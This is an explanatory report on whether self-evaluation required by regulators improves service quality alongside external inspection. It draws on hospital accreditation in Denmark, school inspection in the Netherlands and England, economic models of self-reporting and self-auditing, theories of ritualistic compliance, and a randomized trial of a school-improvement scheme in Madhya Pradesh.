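# Does self-evaluation promoted by a regulator improve quality when external inspection is also present?

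## What self-evaluation under a regulator is, and how it is joined to inspection

Regulators use "self-evaluation" to mean a provider's structured judgement of its own work against stated standards. The provider may be a school, a hospital, a factory, a bank or a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). Many regulators require regular self-evaluation and also rely on external inspection, a check by a body that the provider does not control. The combination is common in schools. *School Self-evaluation and Inspection for Improving U.S. Schools?* (Ryan, Gandha and Ahn, 2013) cites a 2011 count of 29 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that required at least one of the two. Eighteen required both, seven only inspection and four only self-evaluation.

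The argument for combining self-evaluation with inspection is that staff know their own workplace and the people it serves, while an outsider may notice things staff overlook because they are used to them. Brown, McNamara and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Changing Face of School Inspections*, found both points in the research behind the spread of self-evaluation. The persistent concern is ritualism, where staff carry out the required procedures but lose sight of their purpose. If inspectors are coming anyway, self-evaluation might improve the service, or it might mainly produce documents for the inspectors to read.

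### One cycle, in a Danish hospital

In a self-evaluation cycle, a provider rates itself, writes an improvement plan, acts on it and rates itself again. Accreditation makes this cycle part of how an outside body certifies a provider against standards, usually after a self-evaluation and a site visit. Bergenholtz, Hølge-Hazelton and Jarlbaek (2015), in *Organization and evaluation of generalist palliative care in a Danish hospital*, followed a single standard through a 1,060-bed hospital in 2011 and 2012, in enough detail to show the steps.

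The cycle starts with standards. The Danish accreditation institute, IKAS, had one for palliative care, the relief and support of patients whom doctors can no longer cure. Its two indicators were that the hospital had guidelines for such care and that managers and staff knew and used them. The region that ran the hospital had drawn up guidelines in April 2011 and put them on its internal document system.

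In each department, a staff member responsible for quality, usually a nurse, then judged whether the department's wards and clinics met the standard and entered this self-rating in software from IKAS. In early 2012 the hospital collected 56 self-ratings, of which 41 were "fully met", 11 "partially met", one "not met" and three "not relevant". After agreeing with department managers which sections to visit, a team of surveyors with regional training audited 17 of them and found something that required attention in seven. The problems they could flag included staff who did not know the standard, a lack of private rooms for difficult conversations, and missing notes on what staff had told relatives.

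An improvement plan turns findings like these into tasks that the department must complete by a deadline. For example, a ward without a private room would have to find one by a certain date.

The external part was a site visit by IKAS surveyors every three years. In June 2011 they rated this hospital's palliative care standard "met in full". The 2012 self-ratings therefore fell between two visits, as IKAS recommended.

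The follow-up to a visit is easiest to see in Norway. *A retrospective review of how nonconformities are expressed and finalized* (Hovlid, Høifødt and colleagues, 2015) examined the correspondence from 36 Norwegian healthcare inspections that had found breaches of the rules. These were ordinary state inspections, not accreditation visits, but the follow-up has the same form. The inspecting office asked the provider for a plan with time limits, a list of corrective measures, and an account of how managers would supervise the work and judge its effect. The office and the provider exchanged letters until the inspectors closed the case. Sometimes the inspectors closed it once the provider had documented a new guideline or a training course. In other cases they also wanted documented changes in clinical work.

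### A met standard is not the same as a good service

A compliance score is the share of written standards that assessors judge a provider to meet. Service quality is what users receive, such as correct treatment or pupils' learning, and researchers have to measure it separately. Healthcare researchers often distinguish the two using Avedis Donabedian's scheme, in which structure is what an organisation has (buildings, staff, written procedures), process is what its staff do for patients, and outcome is the effect on patients' health. Good structure should help process, and good process should help outcomes, but a provider can have excellent written guidelines and still give poor care. In the Norwegian files, Hovlid and colleagues found no statement of a breach that concerned outcomes.

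At the Danish hospital, Bergenholtz and colleagues compared the IKAS verdict and the self-ratings with a national survey of department managers from late 2011, and found contradictions in 35 of the 56 sections. Fifteen sections had rated the standard fully or partially met although their managers had said in the survey that they had no palliative guidelines. Eight had rated it fully met although the survey recorded that their departments provided no palliative care at all. IKAS could not specify what its surveyors had based their verdict on. Some of the contradictions may not mean that the self-rating was wrong, because the survey and the self-ratings were a few months apart, and a manager who answered "no" may have meant that the department had no guideline of its own beyond the regional one. The study is still good evidence that the score was unreliable, but it doesn't show how good the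 care was, because none of the three sources measured what dying patients received.

Self-evaluation can take the form of an argument instead of ratings against a list. A safety case, for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its author has to explain why the evidence supports the claim, so critics can challenge the reasoning as well as the facts. Some AI developers now publish risk reports, which are their own written assessments of the risks their models pose and may contain a safety case. An external review is an outside body's published judgement of such a report.

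### Three ways to connect the two

Regulators have combined self-evaluation with inspection in three main ways, which differ in what a provider can gain from a flattering self-evaluation.

In the mildest arrangement, self-evaluation serves as preparation for the inspection visit. England worked this way under a framework that its schools inspectorate, Ofsted, issued in 2012 and has since replaced. As Ryan and colleagues describe it, the school judged itself first, and the inspection team then spent two days establishing how far it agreed. Inspectors came every three to five years, whatever the school had written, and gave 48 hours' notice or less. This order is typical of Europe, and Brown and colleagues call it the sequential model. They contrast it with parallel systems, in which the two evaluations run side by side and often have little to do with each other, and with co-operative systems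 such as New Zealand's, in which the school and reviewers try to agree on a shared view of the school.

Under the second arrangement, self-evaluation determines how often inspectors visit or how thoroughly they inspect. The clearest example is the Dutch Educational Supervision Act, in force from September 2002. *On the Impact of the Dutch Educational Supervision Act* (Ehren, Leeuw and Scheerens, 2005) reconstructs the reasoning behind the Act from official documents, checked with 14 of the people responsible for it. A school whose own quality system gave reliable information on how it met the inspectorate's standards would get fewer and lighter visits, though inspectors would still come once a year. Policy makers hoped this would encourage schools to build such systems and give inspectors more time for weak schools.

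An obvious objection is that this arrangement rewards schools for rating themselves favourably. *Evaluatie Wet op het Onderwijstoezicht* (De Jonge, Nijssen and colleagues, 2007), the official evaluation of the Act, reports figures that made the Dutch Education Council doubt the idea. In a network of almost a thousand primary schools, 70% said that they had set targets, while inspectors found targets in 43% of schools. For improvement projects based on quality plans, the figures were 84% and 65%. The two sets of schools may not have been identical, but the gaps are wide. Under the later framework described in *Risk based inspection as of 2009* (Inspectorate of Education, 2010), the inspectorate used its own analysis of risk to set the amount of inspection, with more for high-risk schools and less for the rest.

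The third arrangement lets self-evaluation replace part of the inspection. The same Dutch Act also allowed this. Where a school's data were reliable, inspectors could use them in their own report instead of gathering everything on site. In 2012 Ireland's chief inspector, quoted by Brown and colleagues, described a fuller version as the "ultimate goal", in which schools would evaluate themselves accurately and openly and inspectors would come to evaluate the self-evaluation. Irish practice was more cautious. The inspectorate stopped inspecting every school in a fixed cycle in 2011, but the chief inspector did not list self-evaluation among the criteria for choosing schools. Those criteria were earlier inspection findings, state examination results, information from the education department and the time since the last visit.

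The Netherlands has since given more weight to schools' monitoring of themselves while also inspecting schools more directly. From 2017 its inspectors started from school governing boards' responsibility for quality, an approach the Inspectorate of Education (2023) reinforced in a later framework. The inspectorate then paused its four-yearly examinations of boards to free time for school inspections and planned to restart them in 2026, according to its *Staat van het onderwijs 2026* (2026). A notice from the inspectorate (Inspectie van het Onderwijs, 2025) set out plans for "substantially lighter" visits to about a quarter of boards each year, with closer examination of boards at risk. Since January 2026 inspectors have also made unannounced visits. Joop's *Onderwijsinspectie zet in op flitsbezoek*, an opinion piece that objects to these visits, puts the number at 25 secondary schools in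 one school year. From 2027, schools' own quality assurance and governance will weigh more heavily in the inspectors' judgement, and learning results less, according to Metro's *Geen verbetering in het onderwijs* (2026).

### The inspectorate tends to write the questions

Inspectorates that rely more on self-evaluation also seem to control it more. *School self-evaluations and school inspections in Europe* (van Amelsvoort and Janssens, 2008), an exploratory study, compared eight education inspectorates in seven countries. In England, Scotland, Northern Ireland and the Netherlands, self-evaluation had a strong place in the inspection system and served both improvement and accountability. The inspectorates there also substantially steered its form and content. In the other four systems, self-evaluation had a moderate or weak place and was aimed more at improvement. Hesse and Denmark let schools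 choose how to evaluate themselves, whereas Belgium and Lower Saxony gave them a structure in advance.

The comparison covers only eight inspectorates, and the Belgian and Lower Saxon cases show that a regulator may prescribe the format of self-evaluation without making much use of the results. It also cannot show whether prescribing the format or using the results came first. Still, a link between the two is plausible, because an inspector who wants to use a school's self-evaluation needs it to cover the inspector's own standards in a form that allows comparison with other schools. Ehren and colleagues found this condition in the Dutch Act, and found that it undercut one of the Act's aims. Policy makers wanted schools to develop their own norms, suited to their pupils, but schools received lighter inspections only for providing information on the official indicators.

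A regulator can leave providers some choice in how they evaluate themselves. An inspector in Northern Ireland, quoted by Brown and colleagues, said that schools were free to use other tools, and could add to or modify the official framework "as long as you're not taking away from it". By 2016, however, almost every country with school inspection had self-evaluation instruments written by the inspectorate, which schools were required or strongly advised to use. In practice, then, a provider evaluating itself under a regulator is usually answering questions that somebody else has set.

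### The comparison that would answer the question

Laying out the four possible combinations of self-evaluation and inspection helps show what self-evaluation adds. The numbers in brackets are how many OECD countries had each combination in the 2011 count, which did not include countries that required neither.

| | No self-evaluation | Self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A: inspection only (7) | B: both (18) |
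| No inspection | C: neither | D: self-evaluation only (4) |

The added effect is the difference in quality between inspected providers that evaluate themselves and inspected providers that do not (B minus A). The bottom row concerns the effect of self-evaluation without inspection, which need not be the same. Providers might evaluate themselves more honestly because an inspector will check their evaluation, or less honestly because the inspector will judge it. Comparing the seven countries with the eighteen would not settle the question, because their school systems differ in many other ways.

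Governments often evaluate a scheme by looking at providers before and after its introduction. Suppose that a country introduces self-evaluation and inspection together, and that a measure of hospital care then rises from 60 to 72. Write 0 for the earlier date and 1 for the later one. The hospitals have gone from C₀ to B₁, and the rise breaks down like this:

B₁ − C₀ = (B₁ − A₁) + (A₁ − C₁) + (C₁ − C₀)

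The first bracket is the added effect, the second is what inspection would have achieved alone, and the third is the change that would have happened without any scheme, for example from better drugs. The study measures only the total of 12 points. It could be that inspection produced the whole change and self-evaluation added nothing, or that self-evaluation added 15 points while something else lowered the total by three.

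The effect of self-evaluation is a little easier to isolate if inspection was already in place and the regulator adds only self-evaluation. The second bracket then drops out, but the underlying trend remains, and regulators seldom make other reforms without also changing inspection. The Dutch Act changed self-evaluation and inspection at once. A new inspection framework also changed the working definition of quality partway through the period, so de Jonge and colleagues could not establish from the inspectorate's annual reports how primary schools had developed between 2002 and 2006, let alone what the Act had contributed.

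A sound study therefore needs to compare inspected providers with and without self-evaluation over the same period, with some evidence that the two groups were similar at the start. Well-run hospitals may be the first to volunteer for self-evaluation, and they would probably have done better anyway. The two groups also need the same amount of inspection. If self-evaluation leads to fewer inspection visits, as it did under the Dutch Act, a simple comparison of B with A mixes the effect of self-evaluation with the effect of fewer visits.

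## Why self-evaluation might improve a service or only produce documents

One reason self-evaluation might improve a service is that external inspectors see little of it. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives in 50 multinational companies. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, the government sent one inspector for one day a year and announced the visit. The company's headquarters sent teams twice a year without warning, usually three people for more than a week.

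The company inspectors could also use methods that government inspectors could not. One quality manager suspected that laboratory staff who measured a drug at 80% of its proper strength would assume the test had gone wrong and write down 100%, so he or she occasionally slipped in weak samples to see whether anyone caught them. People also talk more freely to insiders. An American executive told Braithwaite that staff were told to answer only what government inspectors asked, while the company's own compliance staff could ask anyone anything.

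These are anecdotes, mostly from one industry, and they concern headquarters staff checking somebody else's laboratory. Teachers who rate their own lessons have the inside knowledge but are not detached from the work they are judging.

A second argument is that self-evaluation increases commitment. If finding faults is the inspector's job, managers may stop thinking of it as theirs. An Australian drug executive told Braithwaite that if the company fudged a research result, it was up to the health department to find out. Braithwaite expected companies to take rules more seriously if they had written them themselves. He cited a review of organisational research by the psychologist Victor Vroom, which found that people who take part in a decision tend to accept it more readily and carry it out better. By the same reasoning, staff should act more readily on faults they find themselves than on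 those an outsider points out.

That last step is plausible, but Vroom's review was about taking part in decisions, not finding faults. Braithwaite also conceded that commitment would be weaker when the regulator sent a company's rules back for changes. This matters for schools and hospitals, where the inspectorate has usually written the standards before self-evaluation begins.

### Making companies regulate themselves

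Insiders are better able to find violations, but they have less reason to act on them when the remedy is expensive. Rather than simply trusting companies, Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation, which was meant to use insiders' knowledge and give them a reason to act on it.

Each company would write rules for its own operations, and the regulator would approve them or send them back as too weak. The company would then set up an internal compliance group to enforce the approved rules. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the regulator, and failing to do so would be a crime. Breaking the approved rules would also be an offence. Government inspectors would spend most of their time checking whether the compliance group was independent and tough, with occasional spot inspections of the operations themselves. Companies too small to have such a group would still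 get ordinary inspections.

Braithwaite acknowledged that company lawyers would spend more hours on the wording of the rules than any official could, and that some loopholes would get through. Managers who could not openly overrule the compliance group could still underfund it or make its members miserable at work. He therefore wanted to keep some direct inspection, even of large companies. Healy and Braithwaite (2006) later applied the idea to healthcare in *Designing safer health care through responsive regulation*. They judged that self-regulation by the professions was improving but no longer enough, and advised regulators to try persuasion first and move to stronger measures if it failed.

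Reflexive law is a related idea with less emphasis on punishment. The American legal scholar Eric Orts set it out for pollution control in *Reflexive Environmental Law* (1995), taking the term from the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner. The law prescribes a procedure that should lead an organisation to examine its own effects and correct them, rather than prescribing a result such as a maximum level of emissions. Orts's main example was the European Union's eco-management and audit scheme. A firm that joins the scheme audits its own sites and publishes an environmental performance statement that an accredited outsider verifies. *Refining Reflexive Environmental Law by Nature and Nurture* (Ross and de Almeida, 2024) develops the theory by examining how law can build a company's capacity for this kind of reflection.

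A regulator can easily check whether a firm held the audit and published the statement, but will find it much harder to tell whether anyone at the firm thought hard about the findings.

### The price of owning up

Economists have treated the provider as someone who compares costs. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) asked what a regulator gains by letting people report their own violations, and what penalty those who do so should face.

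Their answer is easiest to see with numbers (mine are invented here for illustration, so the notation matters more than the values).

Suppose there are 1,000 providers, inspectors examine one in five of them, and the penalty for a violation is 1,000. A provider that breaks the rule and doesn't report it can expect to pay 200. The regulator then offers a penalty of 200, or slightly less, to any provider that reports its own violation before an inspector calls. Violators report because they can expect to pay no more than if they had stayed silent. The offer doesn't make breaking the rule any more attractive, because the expected penalty is the same as before. If 100 providers break the rule and report it, inspectors need to examine only one in five of the other 900, which means 180 inspections instead of 200.

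If p is the probability of an inspection and s is the penalty for a violation that inspectors find, the penalty for a reported violation should be r = ps. The regulator no longer has to inspect the providers that report, so it saves few inspections where violations are rare. Providers that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a larger one. Early reporting of something like a toxic spill can also limit the damage.

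Kaplow and Shavell also showed that the savings can disappear because the regulator has to process a report from every violator, whereas without reporting it would deal only with those it caught. At p = 0.2, the scheme saves money only if processing a case costs less than a quarter of an inspection. There may also be nothing to save when one officer can watch everybody at once, as police do at a roadside.

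In the model, if the inspection rate and penalties stay the same, providers behave just as they did before self-reporting was introduced. The regulator spends less, but service quality does not improve unless early reports limit harm or the regulator makes good use of the inspections it saves. A self-reporting scheme can therefore be worth having for its savings, even if it does not improve the service for users.

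In practice many violators don't report. Kaplow and Shavell suggested that the discount is often too small, and that some violators know they are unlikely to be caught. Others don't know that they have broken a rule. A firm may not realise, for example, that a chemical it uses is regulated. Self-evaluation is supposed to deal with this kind of ignorance, but the basic model assumes that violators know what they have done.

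### Why a provider might prefer not to look

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, start from the premise that a firm in a complicated regulatory system has to investigate before it can know whether it complies. They cite the oil company Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points for leaking emissions at four facilities in Texas.

Investigating itself can expose a firm to penalties. The brewer Coors reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, at considerable expense and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the state would never have known of the violations without the company's own investigation.

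When a firm investigates itself, it creates records and potential whistle-blowers, so the regulator becomes more likely to learn of any fault the firm leaves unfixed. Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that ordinary fines then give firms too little reason to investigate. If a fault would cost more to fix than the harm it does, investigating it only raises the firm's expected fine. For faults worth fixing, the firm's reward for investigating is avoiding the fine it would otherwise expect, which is low because a regulator is unlikely to discover a fault that nobody has investigated.

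A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the decision depends on inspection. A clinic has a fault with probability 0.5. Looking for it costs 2 and fixing it costs 50. Inspectors find any fault that is present with probability p. The fine is 100 if the clinic did not know about the fault and 200 if it knew and left it unfixed. (Here knowledge raises the fine instead of the chance of detection, but the expected fine for an unfixed fault goes up either way.)

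If the clinic doesn't look, its expected cost is 0.5 × p × 100, or 50p. If it looks and fixes any fault it finds, it pays 2 for looking and has an even chance of paying 50 for the fix, so its expected cost is 27. Looking and then leaving the fault alone costs 2 + 100p, which is always more than not looking. The clinic therefore looks and fixes only when 50p is greater than 27, that is, when p is greater than 0.54.

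| What the clinic does | Expected cost at p = 0.2 | Expected cost at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Does not look | 10 | 40 |
| Looks and fixes any fault | 27 | 27 |
| Looks and leaves any fault | 22 | 82 |

At p = 0.2 the clinic doesn't look for faults, and at p = 0.8 it looks and fixes what it finds. If an unfixed fault does 100 worth of harm to patients, looking and fixing is better for society in both cases, because it costs 27 and prevents an expected harm of 50.

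When p is between 0.25 and 0.54, a clinic that knew about its fault would fix it, because 50 is less than the expected fine of 200p. But it would not choose to look for the fault, so a rule that made it look properly would improve care. Below 0.25, the clinic would not fix the fault even if somebody showed it to the managers.

Like Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, the example assumes that the provider doesn't care about the harm itself, but most nurses and teachers do. Suppose the clinic's staff would pay 40 to be rid of a fault that hurts patients. Not looking then costs 20 + 50p, and the clinic looks whenever p exceeds 0.14. So professional concern and the threat of inspection can partly replace each other, and the same inspection regime may lead one clinic to repair faults and another to avoid looking for them. In most schools and hospitals the "fine" would be something other than money,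 such as a bad published grade or more frequent inspections.

### Can the regulator make looking safe?

American regulators tried to reassure firms in two ways. Some states created a legal privilege, described in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), that kept a firm's confidential documents out of court if they came from a regular self-audit programme. By 2000, 21 states had some form of privilege. The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, reduced penalties for firms that found their own violations, disclosed them promptly, corrected them and prevented a recurrence. Under the 1995 version of the policy, a firm with a systematic audit programme could avoid the entire part of the fine that reflected the gravity of the violation if it disclosed the violation within 10 days and corrected it within 60. Violations that caused serious harm did not qualify.

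The legal scholar David Dana objected that immunity for violations that firms find through self-audits would weaken their reasons to prevent violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico's ideal solution avoids this by raising the fine for firms that have not looked. In the clinic example at p = 0.2, a fine above 270 for a fault it didn't know about would be enough to make the clinic look for faults and fix them.

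The trouble is that regulators can rarely observe whether a firm really looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed three indirect signs. One is how the regulator found the violation. If incriminating internal documents led inspectors to it, the firm had probably investigated, and the fine should be lower. In their numerical example, investigating doubles the chance of detection from 15% to 30%, but investigators are much more likely to be caught through documents. A fine of eight times the harm without documents, and about one and a third times the harm with them, makes the expected fine the same for both kinds of firm. (The article's wording gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the sum works only with one and a third.)

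The second sign is disclosure, since a firm can truthfully report only what it has found. But a firm may disclose small violations in the hope that inspectors will leave the serious ones alone. The later study in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* found a pattern consistent with this: the violations that firms disclosed under the EPA policy were minor compared with those that the agency's own inspections uncovered. This does not prove concealment, because firms may be better at finding small problems.

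Under the third proposal, which Pfaff and Sanchirico call inverse negligence, the regulator penalizes ignorance by adding a fine for any fault that the firm would have fixed had it known about it. This requires the regulator to know roughly what repairs cost.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also doubted that self-reporting would save as many inspections as Kaplow and Shavell's model implies. A regulator has to keep enough inspectors to make its threat believable, even if every violator confesses. Firms that have not investigated their own compliance don't know of any violations to report, so they still need to be inspected.

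### Documents for the inspector

Once a regulator requires self-evaluation, a provider can write one up without really examining its service. Sociologists described this kind of behaviour long before regulators began to rely on self-evaluation.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (John Meyer and Brian Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. A school with a planning committee and an evaluation policy looks like a proper school, which helps it keep its funding and public support. When the formal structure gets in the way of daily work, staff quietly separate the two, so the committee meets and the policy exists while teachers carry on as before. Close inspection would expose this gap, so organisations tend to turn evaluation into a ceremony as well.

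Michael Power, a professor of accounting, raised a similar doubt about auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't observe most of an organisation's work, so they increasingly check its systems for controlling that work. This gives organisations a reason to build systems that are easy to audit. Power described two ways this can go wrong. In one, a specialised unit deals with the auditors and everyone else ignores them, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect. In the other, the audit makes the work worse, because staff come to value what they can document over what their clients need. Self-evaluation could therefore harm a service as well as waste staff time.

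The word "ritualism" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who classified people by whether they accepted their society's goals and its approved means of reaching them. A ritualist has given up on the goal but still follows the approved means. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) applied the idea to regulation in *Regulating Aged Care*, a book based partly on fieldwork in Australian nursing homes. A nursing home might, for example, complete every care plan on time without anybody using the plans to care for residents. This can happen without anyone lying, because the staff and the inspector may all sincerely believe that good care consists of completing the plans.

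Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), described how a company can set up a compliance system for show, to reduce or avoid liability while it keeps profiting from breaking the law. American law reduces or removes a company's liability for many kinds of misconduct if the company has an "effective" internal compliance system, such as a code of conduct with training and monitoring. But the outward signs of an effective system are easy to copy, and courts and regulators find it hard to tell whether a system works. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a system's failure to prevent the offence in question does not by itself show that it was ineffective.

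Krawiec counted enforced self-regulation among the approaches that underrate this danger. She thought that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations, and she did not claim that all compliance systems are shams. But she argued that the evidence that these systems work was poor, while the law's rewards for having one were large. Even honest companies then have to spend more on compliance systems than they need to, in case something goes wrong and a court compares them with their competitors.

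The clinic example shows how a reward of this kind can leave patients worse off. Suppose a self-evaluation written without looking for faults costs 1, and the regulator cuts the fine for an unknown fault from 100 to 60 for any clinic with a self-evaluation on file. At p = 0.8, a clinic that files an empty self-evaluation has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 60 = 25, while looking and fixing still costs 27. The discount therefore leads a clinic that would have repaired its fault to write a document instead, and patients are worse off than if the regulator had ignored self-evaluation. This result depends on inspectors being unable to tell an empty self-evaluation from a real one, so their skill at reading these documents matters as much as the size of the discount.

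### What each account predicts

The accounts predict different results for four things researchers can measure. Some of the entries below are inferences from the theories, which were not about school or hospital ratings.

| Account | Compliance scores | Service quality | Accuracy of self-ratings | Around inspection dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside knowledge and commitment | Rise as staff fix faults | Rises too | High; staff record faults that inspectors missed | Little change, because the work is continuous |
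| Reward for reporting | Unchanged, though more violations come to light | Unchanged at the same level of inspection | High for faults the provider knows about | Reports arrive before a visit that providers expect |
| Fear of finding faults | Rise only where inspectors are likely to find faults | Same pattern | Low, because nobody has looked | Looking and repairs increase as a visit approaches |
| Documents for the inspector | Rise | Flat, or lower if paperwork displaces care | Low, and flattering where ratings carry rewards | Paperwork surges before a visit and then lapses |

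Rising compliance scores are weak evidence that self-evaluation improves a service, because scores can also rise when staff only produce documents for the inspector. Measuring service quality distinguishes these two explanations much better. But a scheme meant to reduce the number of inspections could still be useful if service quality stayed flat.

Staff in the Danish hospital sections that reported meeting a palliative care standard without having guidelines may not have checked, may have mistaken paperwork for the service itself, or may have been anxious to please. One way to help distinguish these causes would be to ask the same staff for a confidential rating that nobody could use against them. Those who had inflated their rating to please would give a lower one in private, while the others would give much the same rating as before.

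A burst of activity before an inspection is also ambiguous. Fear of inspectors may have finally made the provider look for faults, in which case some of the fixes should last, or the provider may only have tidied its files. To tell which, researchers would need to measure the service itself, as well as the files, some months after the inspection.

The economic models also predict that the effect self-evaluation adds to inspection will depend on how likely inspectors are to find faults. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested a version of this prediction on American factories. If it holds, a regulator that cuts inspections because providers now evaluate themselves may remove their reason to do it properly.

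## A randomized trial of assessments and improvement plans in Indian schools

In 2014 the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh launched a scheme in which government schools would receive a rating against written standards, write an improvement plan, and get regular visits from officials to check their progress. This is a self-evaluation cycle, except that the schools did not rate themselves. Muralidharan and Singh (2020) reported a randomized trial of the scheme in *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale*. Almost every school in the scheme got its rating, and the ratings were informative, but attendance, teaching and learning did not change.

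In the trial, a government official and an outside assessor rated the schools. Schools began rating themselves in a later, much larger version of the scheme. Muralidharan and Singh also evaluated that version, using a weaker method, and again found no effect on learning.

### The scheme

In 2016, only 31% of fifth-grade pupils in the state's government schools could read a second-grade text and only 15.3% could do division, according to *The Impact of a Public Sector Management Program on Student Learning Outcomes*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials. The state designed the scheme with Absolute Return for Kids (ARK), a London education organisation, and planned to extend it to about 100,000 schools. In the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, the researchers called it one of the most ambitious recent attempts by a developing country's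 government to improve how its schools are run.

The rating tool drew on British school inspection. Silberstein, in *When the Devil’s Not in the Details*, a commentary on the trial, says that the state and its consultants spent two years piloting the tool and adapting it to local conditions. It covered seven areas, which IDR's *Why an ineffective school improvement programme was scaled up* lists as mentoring, management, teaching, support for pupils, dealings with parents and the school's management committee, academic results, and pupils' personal and social development. (IDR is the India Development Review, an online magazine.)

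Each school then got an improvement plan, usually three or four pages long, with targets it could reach step by step. School staff, local officials and community members contributed to the plan. The plan and the rating went onto a website where senior officials could read them. A local official was supposed to return every quarter to review progress.

No reward or penalty depended on the rating or on carrying out the plan. Silberstein suggests that the designers wanted a cooperative atmosphere and so avoided anything that looked like holding schools to account.

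### Who rated the schools

Descriptions of the scheme can make it unclear whether it was an inspection or a self-evaluation. In a 2019 abstract, Muralidharan and Singh described assessments by external school inspectors. J-PAL calls the assessments independent, but also says school officials failed to treat the scheme as a reflective exercise in self-evaluation. IDR likewise says the scheme was meant to be self-evaluation.

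The state groups its schools into clusters of around 40, each with "resource coordinators", who are the officials closest to the schools. A coordinator rated each school with the help of an outside assessor, such as a retired head teacher. The state wanted staff and parents to take part, and they had a say in the improvement plan, but they didn't rate the school. So the rating was a mild form of external inspection, followed by planning that was partly the school's own.

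The later national scheme, Shaala Siddhi, reversed the roles by having schools rate themselves and outside assessors check the ratings. It therefore combined self-evaluation with inspection.

| | Scheme in the trial | Shaala Siddhi |
|---|---|---|
| Who rated the school | A coordinator and an outside assessor | The school, with a check by outside assessors |
| Improvement plan | Three or four pages | More detailed |
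| Schools in Madhya Pradesh | 1,774 | About 25,000 |
| Method of evaluation | Randomized trial | Matched pairs |
| Effect on learning | None found | None found |

The trial therefore tests a step that every self-evaluation cycle relies on, which is whether a school that has been shown its weaknesses and has a plan to deal with them then does so. It does not measure the added effect of self-evaluation. It also can't test Braithwaite's argument about commitment, because that argument implies that staff would act more readily on faults they had found themselves.

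### What changed and what didn't

The researchers worked in five districts with 308 clusters and 11,235 schools. They drew 153 clusters at random and assigned 51 of them, with 1,774 schools, to the scheme. The other 102 clusters, with 3,661 schools, continued as before. Assigning whole clusters was sensible because a coordinator who ran the scheme in half of their schools might also have changed how they treated the other half.

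Between September 2015 and February 2016, the research team visited a random subset of schools in three rounds to record absence and see how the schools were working. It gave pupils its own Hindi and mathematics tests in March 2016, and used their scores on official tests and school averages from the state's annual assessment. CASI's *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale*, a recorded talk at the University of Pennsylvania, mentions an audit by Singh that found official scores severely inflated, so the independent tests were important.

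The first half of the scheme worked. Assessors rated 93% of the schools assigned to it, and the great majority of schools uploaded a plan. The ratings predicted later test scores and teacher absence, so the assessors could evidently tell stronger schools from weaker ones.

That is an achievement, but a school also needs to know what to change. A rating can identify schools where pupils will learn little without showing what those schools should do differently. The trial shows that the ratings were good at identifying these schools. It provides much less evidence on whether they helped head teachers decide what to change, because hardly anybody seems to have acted on the plans.

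The quarterly follow-up mostly did not happen. Coordinators visited schools in the scheme no more often than other schools, and stayed no longer. The comments that visiting officials wrote in school registers did not differ between the two groups. School management committees, which include parents, were no more active in schools in the scheme.

The researchers found no effect on the time teachers spent teaching, their use of textbooks and workbooks, or how often they checked homework. About 33% of teachers and 44% of pupils were absent on a typical visit, with or without the scheme. The researchers also found no effect on scores in their own tests or the schools' tests, either three to four months after the intervention or 15 to 18 months after the rollout.

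"No effect" always means no effect large enough for the study to detect, and the number of clusters gives a rough idea of how large that is. Call the standard deviation of the clusters' average scores s. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then about

s × √(1/51 + 1/102) = 0.17s

and a 95% confidence interval reaches about 0.34s on either side of the estimate. Suppose that s is 0.3, measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores. The interval then reaches about 0.1 in each direction. A gain of 0.1 would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile. The value of 0.3 is an assumption and not a result from the trial, but it suggests that Muralidharan and Singh could have missed a very small gain and would probably have noticed a moderate one.

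Better management might take years to raise test scores, so the learning results alone would be harder to interpret. But teachers' attendance and the coordinators' visits could have changed within weeks. If neither had changed after more than a year, there is little reason to expect that learning would have improved later.

### Expansion to 600,000 schools

The state went on to cover about 25,000 schools, as it had planned before the trial, and did so as part of Shaala Siddhi. According to J-PAL, the state tried to act on the researchers' findings by giving teaching, learning and work with parents priority over administrative compliance in its training for schools. Silberstein, however, writes that the main official reaction was to change the paperwork, for example by making the improvement plans more complicated. Both may be right, since J-PAL also says that the new plans were more detailed.

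Muralidharan and Singh could not randomize this larger scheme, so they paired each school in it with a similar school outside it and averaged the differences within these matched pairs. They again found no effect on learning.

The method depends on the two schools in a pair being alike in everything that matters for learning. Randomization makes the groups alike on average, but matching does so only for characteristics that the researchers have data on. The comparison could hide a real benefit if, for instance, officials had chosen schools with problems that the data did not capture, and it would make the scheme look better than it was if they had chosen schools with unusually keen head teachers.

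Still, this part of the research comes closest to testing what self-evaluation adds, because here the schools rated themselves. But outside assessors also checked the ratings of schools in Shaala Siddhi, so the study measures the combined effect of self-evaluation and some extra inspection. The simplest reading is that neither did much for learning, though a benefit from one could in principle have cancelled harm from the other.

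The national scheme has since reached more than 600,000 schools, and J-PAL reports that it should eventually cover 1.6 million.

### How the paperwork became the task

Muralidharan and Singh interviewed head teachers, teachers and local supervisors in six districts to find out why so little had changed. The interviews took place during the expansion, so some answers were about Shaala Siddhi and not the scheme in the trial. One head teacher said that by the time some teachers had worked out the paperwork, they had "forgotten what was Shaala Siddhi itself".

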